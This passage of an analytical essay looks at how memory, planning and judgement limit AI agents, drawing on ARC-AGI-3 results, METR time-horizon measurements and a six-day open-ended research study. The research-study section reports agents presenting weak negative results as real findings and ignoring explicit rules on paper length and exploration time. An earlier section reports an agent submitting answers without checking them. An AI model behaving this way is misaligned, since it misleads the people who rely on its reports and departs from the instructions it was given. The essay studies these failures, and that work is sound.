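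For learning in context, the harness kept complete records of past attempts, which is closer to a log than to written notes. For learning in weights, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model. They tried two training methods. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and reinforces the better attempts:

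$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so $A_i$ is $+0.75$ for each success and $-0.25$ for each failure. If all 16 fail with the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. SDPO, the other method, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given a successful attempt or the grader's feedback.

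| What changes | Python library | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, by GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

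(The context rows are for the best of four ways of choosing which records to keep.)

Context improved performance more than twice as much as the better weight method, and it required storing at most one successful attempt per task. In the Python library, GRPO learned from at least 352 attempts, 16 for each of 22 tasks, and still gained less than half as much. If anything, the comparison favors the weight methods, because few employers would let an agent try each job 16 times and grade every attempt.

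The exception is the database environment, where GRPO and context did about equally well. It had 44 tasks, about twice as many as the others. Weight updates may take longer to improve performance, in which case these short runs understate their value. The scores cover only the four environments, so they don't show whether training made the model worse at other tasks.

Adding GRPO to the best context method raised the average by only 2.2 points, which is small given how much the results varied between runs. But GRPO improved the average for all four ways of choosing records, which is stronger evidence for combining it with context methods. For one of the four, it added 6.3 points, with gains in all 20 pairs of runs. Adding SDPO helped with two of the four and hurt with the other two.

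The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With past attempts in its context, the agent stopped looking up what it had already found out. In the file environment, it soon almost stopped consulting the documentation. In the last laboratory task of one run, it succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent trained with GRPO succeeded in 5.

But it also stopped checking new things. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted its answer without running a query to test it. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agent tested its queries again but still skipped the lookups it no longer needed. On the file tasks, the combined agent was also more likely to read back the final result before finishing. After requesting money from roommates for an electricity bill, for example, it checked the requests, whereas the agent with context alone stopped as soon as it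 had sent them.

This fits the distinction between facts and skills quite well. The agent got facts about its surroundings from past attempts and the habit of checking its work from training. A short note such as "run the query before you submit it" might have had the same effect as the training with much less compute, but Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't try one.

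## Memory and planning together in unfamiliar games

The agents in that comparison had a stated task and could usually look up how their tools worked. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of 135 small video games, the player has to work out the rules, controls and goal of each game without instructions.

Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing changes until the player acts. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player can rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can bounce off each other.

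Each game has at least six levels. The first is meant to be easy, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels. In the game g50t, the player can rewind, which creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRO-LONG* that the player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open. This takes memory and planning together, because the player's past moves become part of the next plan.

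### Scoring by number of actions

A player who tries everything will eventually stumble on some solutions, so the score depends on how few actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

In the technical paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, so the AI scores $(10/100)^2 = 0.01$, or 1%. With 20 actions, it would have scored 25%. In an official run, this AI would score 0%, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. Time spent thinking doesn't lower the score.

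Later levels count for more because each level is weighted by its number. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last is worth 6/21. A model that beat only the first level of every such game, at a human pace, would score a little under 5%.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the official play logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

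### Three ways to lose

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of the two models. Coding agents compared each replay with a written strategy for the game, and people checked the findings. The analysis found three common failures.

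The most frequent failure was seeing an effect without forming a rule. In a game called cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint. It never combined these facts to work out that it could copy the target picture by rotating the container and then dipping it.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, and in other replays, models formed theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. A slight visual resemblance was enough to make a model use its actions to test rules from the wrong game.

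The third failure was winning a level without learning from it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, but the second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking each target to "fill" it until the run ended.

More memory wouldn't have helped Opus there, because the lesson it carried from level 1 to level 2 was false. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often described the right idea, such as a mirror effect in ar25, but then went back to guessing whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

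GPT-5.5's indecision could partly be a memory problem. OpenAI later found that the test harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and any short notes it had written in its replies, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Each board takes 4,096 characters, one per square, so the history could hold about 42 boards. It's unclear how much this hurt GPT-5.5, because the default test didn't return its reasoning and the foundation had to study it in a separate mode.

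### Astra with two kinds of memory

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, notes only | Score, reasoning kept and history compacted | Cost, notes only | Cost, reasoning kept and history compacted |
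|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The usual headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two levels of effort. At matching effort levels, the adapter added 36 points at max, 45 at high and 80 at low. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with notes only at maximum effort by 34 points; the run with the adapter was also cheaper.

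Oddly, with notes only, the model scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as it did at "low". The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't explain this. The most likely reason is that a model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At "low", the model does some of its thinking in private, and the harness discards that part. The adapter results fit this explanation, since the model scored higher at "low" than at "none" once the harness kept the reasoning. But ARC Prize publishes single runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

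This is about as close as anyone has come to a memory experiment on a frontier model with games it hasn't seen. But the adapter both keeps the private reasoning and changes what happens when the history gets long. OpenAI's earlier test on GPT-5.6 Sol also turned on both settings together, so neither test shows how much each contributed.

OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness takes memory away from Astra and also puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for. A model trained to keep everything important in its notes might do much better with notes only.

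François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, considers it fair to test with the adapter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but not to general settings that any customer can use. But the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra does not yet meet that standard.

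### How much came from a better model?

The score rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for Astra with notes only. The standard harness also changed, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

The original ARC-AGI-3 prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with just the name of an action, so they carried over nothing useful. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly, as it explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It didn't retest the six models it had already scored because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000.

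| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard prompt | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | Original | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | Original | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | Revised | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Revised | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Revised | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Revised | 62.7% |

So the fair starting point is GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. Even if the new prompt explained the entire rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol, it would not explain the later gain of about 55 points, which came in two months under the same prompt. Higher spending could explain a little of that gain. The foundation's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all of Astra's runs cost more than that, and a spending limit may have cut some of Sol's games short.

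It is also possible to compare the two improvements roughly, using OpenAI's results for Sol at maximum effort.

| | Notes only | Reasoning kept, history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory handling added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Using Astra instead of Sol added 49 points with notes only and 60 with the adapter. The two rows use different games, so these differences are only approximate. The public games are described as easier in the technical paper but harder in the foundation's current policy. Sol's official score was lower on the semi-private games, so the comparison probably understates how much Astra improved the results.

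Some of the model's gain was a gain in memory. The foundation observed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. Without help from the harness, Astra developed a shorthand, close to algebra, for recording where each object was, what each control did and which moves should come next. This let it fit a working model of the game into a few lines. It is therefore hard to treat $C$ and $M$ as separate ingredients, because the base model determines what gets recorded in memory.

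Sol's score of 38.3% may be the most important result for judging whether memory and planning are enough. Sol had the same kind of memory that took Astra to nearly 100%, but it still scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. Memory closed almost all of the remaining gap only once the base model was good enough.

### Adding a searchable log

Fox and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on the public games. They took an ordinary coding agent, which could already write notes and run programs, and added only a log file to which the harness appended every action and resulting board. GPT-5.5's score, averaged over five runs, rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points.

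The agent's own notes helped much less. When the researchers wiped the agent's files before every call, the score fell by about four points without the log and by half a point with it. Shrinking the context window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 didn't hurt performance when the agent had the log.

The log was only useful if the agent could search it well. When it could only read files, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%, no better than the full agent without a log. Text search raised the score to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%, though the agent can also use Python to simulate the game and look for a route.

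In one run, Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the game and replayed every logged action through it. Fable 5 revised its rule wherever the simulator's boards differed from the recorded ones. This directly remedies the first failure in the spring replays. An agent with a full record can test a rule against everything that has happened so far without taking another action in the game.

The log helped much more in some games than in others. The agent did well with or without it in games like cd82, where the board mostly shows how the puzzle works. But in m0r0, a maze with two blocks that the player controls together, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

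The same researchers tried carrying the log from one game to the next in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Over five games in a row, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, although the difference in the first game was small. All five games used the same random seed, which presumably produces the same dungeon each time, so some of the gain may have come from knowing where the stairs were rather than from playing better.

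*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports another gain from memory alone. With the same model and instructions, agents scored 50.2% on the public games with a dedicated memory system and 38.4% with plain text files. These scores come from one run per game, and Fox and colleagues found that scores varied widely between runs.

However, the winner of the foundation's June contest for open-source entries used a small model that kept only its most recent messages as it played. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the winning team credits better base models and the ability to see the board as an image, and says that hand-built tools made its agent worse. When a model is weak enough, giving it a longer memory probably isn't the first improvement to make.

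### Does the agent need a model of the game?

Hassabis and LeCun both think that planning depends on a world model, and several teams have built one into their agents as a Python program that predicts the next board. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four ways of using such a program with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent scored highest, 88.5%, if it could decide when to ask for a model of the game. When the harness automatically repaired the model after every wrong prediction, the model became much more accurate, but the agent scored only 83.1%.

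Their explanation is that a program can predict every board correctly and still leave out the player's goal. Without the goal, a planner can't search for a way to reach it. The need to work out the goal is the main difficulty the games add to the planning problems with known rules, where the task file gives the goal.

Stronger models seem not to need an explicit program. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels without being required to keep one, and switching to a more capable model often raised the score more than changing the harness did. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison in November with GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.68% on the public games. A perfect public score cost $2,986 with Opus 5 in July and about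 $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

Scores on the public games deserve somewhat less weight, because anyone can study the games and newer models came out after the games did. The foundation doesn't count these scores as evidence of progress toward AGI. They are still useful for comparing harnesses on the same model, which most of these studies do.

### Astra and people

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected that AI would eventually solve the games but would still need far more exploration than a person.

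The human median covers only people who finished the level, which makes Astra's result more impressive. But people had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for each game they completed, however many moves it took, and had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. It made sense for them to press a few keys to see what happened, while a model can think with no time limit before each move. The models weren't told how the test would score them either.

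Astra's run at maximum effort in the adapter cost about $315 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. This difference may not last, because the price of a given score has been falling quickly.

### Later models, and what the games leave out

Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't show which harness was used, but it gives GPT-6's adapter score, so the newer scores may also depend on the providers' own memory features. It is unclear how well these models would do with only notes.

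Cheaper models are far behind. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles. Evidently, a model can be good at finding a rule from a few examples and still be bad at finding out what it needs to know by acting.

It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were to the best models. The technical paper argues that developers' training data had come to cover the two earlier ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the tests' code for turning numbers into colours without being told it. A developer could similarly train a model on thousands of invented games. Nothing in the foundation's account of Astra suggests this happened, and the semi-private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. But practice on enough similar games would make any new one less novel.

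The foundation doesn't call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and goals, which also make memory much easier than it is at work. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so once an agent records a rule correctly, it can rely on that rule for the rest of the level. At work, someone may later withdraw a rule, or a mobile app in another repository may depend on it.

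## Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can undo a bad move, but an agent that works on a company's software for days may not find out about a mistake until other work depends on it. Long tasks also tend to include choices with no correct answer to check against, such as which of two projects to spend the week on. So when an agent fails at a long task, it's hard to tell whether it made a careless error, forgot something or chose badly.

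### How errors add up

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each step wrong with probability $p$. It catches and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, and a single unrepaired mistake ruins the task. Its chance of success is then

$$\big(1 - p(1-r)\big)^n.$$

With 100 steps, a 1% error rate per step and no repairs, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% and it succeeds about 90% of the time. With 1,000 steps, its success rate falls to about 37% even with these repairs.

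The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy per step valuable. An agent that doesn't correct its mistakes will finish a 69-step task about half the time if it gets 99% of steps right. If it gets 99.9% right, it will finish a 693-step task equally often. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that, for this reason, progress can look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks models can finish is growing exponentially.

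The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Real tasks break this assumption. In experiments for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models received the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context window contains their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model think before it answered reduced it. The effect of earlier mistakes is a problem for agents that keep a complete record of their work, since the record includes those mistakes.

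Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those first steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, although for one model these added only 144 tokens. An agent's record on short tasks may therefore overstate how well it will begin a long one.

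*LEAD* (2026) also attributes failures on long puzzles to mistakes in carrying out a simple plan, and concludes that an agent has to split such a task into parts to stay reliable. If that is right, some failures on long tasks happen because the base model makes too many small errors and doesn't catch enough of them, not because of bad memory or bad planning.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task agents can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In Zhao's notation,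 the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. It does not directly measure how long the agent works, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A collection of short tasks also does not count as a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks.

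The curve alone doesn't show how an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, so that its success rate would halve with each fixed increase in task length. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve can't support that conclusion, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

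Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50% risk. The agent fails about 25% of one-hour tasks. But it fails ten-hour tasks only slightly more often than nine-hour ones, because it almost always fails the riskier tasks at either length. Someone who didn't know there were two kinds of task would think the hourly risk fell from about 25% in the first hour to about 1% in the tenth, even though the risk for each kind stayed the same.

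METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs on a task would have come out the same way only about 3% of the time. So most of these failures weren't random. GPT-5 consistently lacked something it needed for about a third of the tasks, and the time horizon doesn't show what that was.

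### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is a little over three eight-hour days, so the "full working week" in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) is slightly generous.

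Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the same ratio applied now, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours. This is a rough guide, because the ratio comes from older models on older tasks.

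The number of hours is uncertain for other reasons too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January, used 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

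ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the times people took on tasks could change the time horizons. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28–47%.

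The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, but it is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The recent growth is more impressive because it has come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

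### Real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success. METR also compares agents with people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire, since an experienced employee would already know much of what the task requires.

Agents seem to do much worse on the work that companies give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks their models can finish for their own employees 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

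The comparison is indirect, because Naam extrapolated the METR figures for these models from a different index of their abilities. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But the uncertainty in the human times is too small to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

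Newer models haven't closed the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two named in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

These failures could support either side. An agent that doesn't know how a company does things lacks a kind of memory that employees build up over months, but if it has that memory and still hands in poor work, it lacks something else.

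### Long tasks that need little memory

Epoch AI also runs the clearest test of very long programming tasks. In O'Connell (2026), *MirrorCode*, an AI has to rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code, which could take a programmer weeks. Models can now do this from start to finish.

MirrorCode involves a lot of work but very little judgement. The original program determines what counts as correct, so nobody has to decide what the software should do or whether anyone will want it. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that agents can keep a large job coherent when the target is fixed.

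Success on long tasks is weaker evidence about long-term memory. A job that takes a person weeks may take an agent far fewer steps, because agents often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things, as METR explains. If the whole history fits in the context window, the agent can finish without storing anything. Otherwise it has to rely on compaction or notes, but only until the end of the job.

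The same is true of METR's horizons. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. But both people and agents start every task from nothing, so forgetting everything between tasks doesn't lower an agent's score.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggested in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents might handle very long projects by splitting them up and keeping their own documentation. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The November update gives a much shorter horizon, 27 hours, but on harder tasks. If Cotra is right, an agent could do a lot with good notes and a sensible division of the work, without any change to its weights. This would support the claim that memory and planning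 are enough, at least for projects that divide neatly.

### Six days on a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested sustained work on problems with no answer key. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, gave each to an agent, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents also had full access to the web, but couldn't look up the answers there because the papers were unpublished.

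The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering without help. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled, the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and the writing was dense.

The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs don't all point to the same missing ability:

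| What the agents did | What they seem to have lacked |
|---|---|
| Presented weak negative results from small or artificial datasets as real findings | Judgement |
| Responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study | Judgement, invention or planning |
| Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach again | Planning |
| Stopped with hours left and less than half of the money for model calls spent | Planning |
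| Ignored explicit rules about paper length and how long to explore | Memory or executive function |

Better planning and memory would probably have fixed the last two. An agent that checked its instructions and budget every few hours could have followed the length limit and used its remaining time. It is much less obvious that they would have fixed the first. The agents understood the research questions and proposed approaches close to those in the original papers, but they tested the ideas so badly that the results meant little, and they didn't recognise this as a problem.

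The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Opus 4.8 is no longer close to the best model. Still, the grades weren't near the borderline, and it's hard to see how the graders' preference for their own method would explain why a paper broke the conference's length limit.

In a separate project, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent also chose the question, and repeatedly produced a complete, checkable paper without any research input from people. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and gave them low marks for novelty. The study concludes that these agents now most need help choosing questions that matter. AI reviewers may not be reliable judges of this, and nobody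 had calibrated them against human decisions, but their verdict agrees with what the human experts said about the agents in the six-day test.

### How much does the harness explain?

Kirgis and colleagues worried that their harness, OpenClaw, might have caused the failures. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness OpenAI makes for its own models, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of OpenClaw was the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, since they changed both at once.

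Harnesses had a much larger effect in ARC-AGI-3, where preserving Astra's reasoning and compacting its history added 36 points at maximum effort. This makes sense because agents do badly in these games when they lose track of what they have discovered, and a harness can fix that. A harness can also provide reminders of a deadline, but it can't easily detect that an agent's dataset is too small to prove anything unless someone has built that knowledge into it.

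The effect on METR's horizons is harder to judge. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it by testing every model in its own harness, Inspect. Inspect is in fact open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, and METR's later description of its method lists Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses it can choose from. When METR moved from its old testing software to Inspect, most horizons changed only a little. Claude Opus 4.5's, for example, went from 289 minutes to 270, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But METR wasn't comparing a good memory with a bad one when it made the switch.

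Chen and colleagues list how much of a system's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness as one of the most important measurements the field still lacks. The experiment would be simple but expensive. Researchers would run several models in several harnesses on the same long tasks and see whether changing the model or the harness makes more difference.

### METR's judgement tasks

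METR's November update also includes tasks that software can't grade. In one, a model designs a new test of AI that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff score the design. Choosing what to measure is a large part of METR's job, so its staff are well placed to recognise a good design.

The news reports describe the results differently. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal says that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a milder criticism because a design can contain useful ideas without being ready to run. METR's own wording is the safest guide. It describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" only a year earlier.

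In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks like these are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has only a few such tasks, so there is not yet a trend comparable to the one for time horizons.

METR's older tasks can't fill the gap. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that would predict which of those tasks are unusually easy or hard for AI given their length, and found almost none. Tasks that needed only known approaches stood out slightly on one of the measures. The essay's explanation is that all the tasks are software problems that a computer can grade, which leaves out most of the work where you would expect judgement to matter.

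### Is judgement a separate ingredient?

Judgement here means choosing well when you won't soon find out whether you were right. It includes knowing which question is worth a month's work, when a result is good enough, and when to stop and ask someone what a vague phrase like "for now" means.

Someone who thinks memory and planning are enough could say that this is only planning with slow feedback. A programming agent runs its tests, sees an error and fixes it, so its repair rate $r$ is high. A researcher who picks a bad question may not find out for a year, so $r$ is close to zero. Training by reinforcement learning also works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Models have therefore had less practice at choices like the researcher's. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents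 did worse when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information.

However, slow feedback can't be the whole explanation. In the six-day research test, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents got this criticism within hours but mostly responded by adding caveats. That could be a failure of planning, since planning includes revising a plan that isn't working. But the agents also needed judgement to tell fatal flaws from routine complaints, which was hard because the reviewers never accepted a draft.

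The philosophical arguments are better evidence that human-level AI needs something besides long-term memory and planning. An argument fits easily in the context window, and scoring it requires no memory of earlier sessions and no long sequence of actions. If models score arguments worse than people do, poor memory or planning is unlikely to be the reason. The evidence is still weak because philosophy has no answer key. "Worse" presumably means further from the scores that experts gave, and a model could sometimes disagree with the experts for good reasons.

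Even if judgement is separate, it may belong to the capable base model that the claim assumes. Newer models moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", which suggests that ordinary progress may supply the missing judgement. The claim would then survive, but only because $C$ supplied much of what people usually credit to $M$ and $P$.

Judgement might also come from memory. An experienced research supervisor has watched many promising projects fail, and an agent may likewise need to learn from how past choices turned out. To test whether notes are enough for this, a researcher could show an agent a hundred old project proposals and their outcomes, then see whether it gets better at identifying the successful projects in a different set. Notes are enough if the agent improves with the records in its context window, but if it improves only after training on them, the memory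 has to be in the weights.

A version of the six-day test could distinguish between the other explanations. The same agent would work on the same questions several times, each time with a human assistant who helps in only one way. The first would keep the agent's notes and remind it of its instructions. The second would manage the schedule and budget, and point out when an approach had stalled. The third would only answer questions such as "is this dataset good enough?" or "is this result worth reporting?" If help with the notes or the schedule raised the grades to a publishable level, the problem was memory or planning. If only the answers about quality did, the agent lacked judgement. The main obstacle is finding enough graders, because an expert on the exact question needed days to assess each paper, and Kirgis and colleagues could manage only two.
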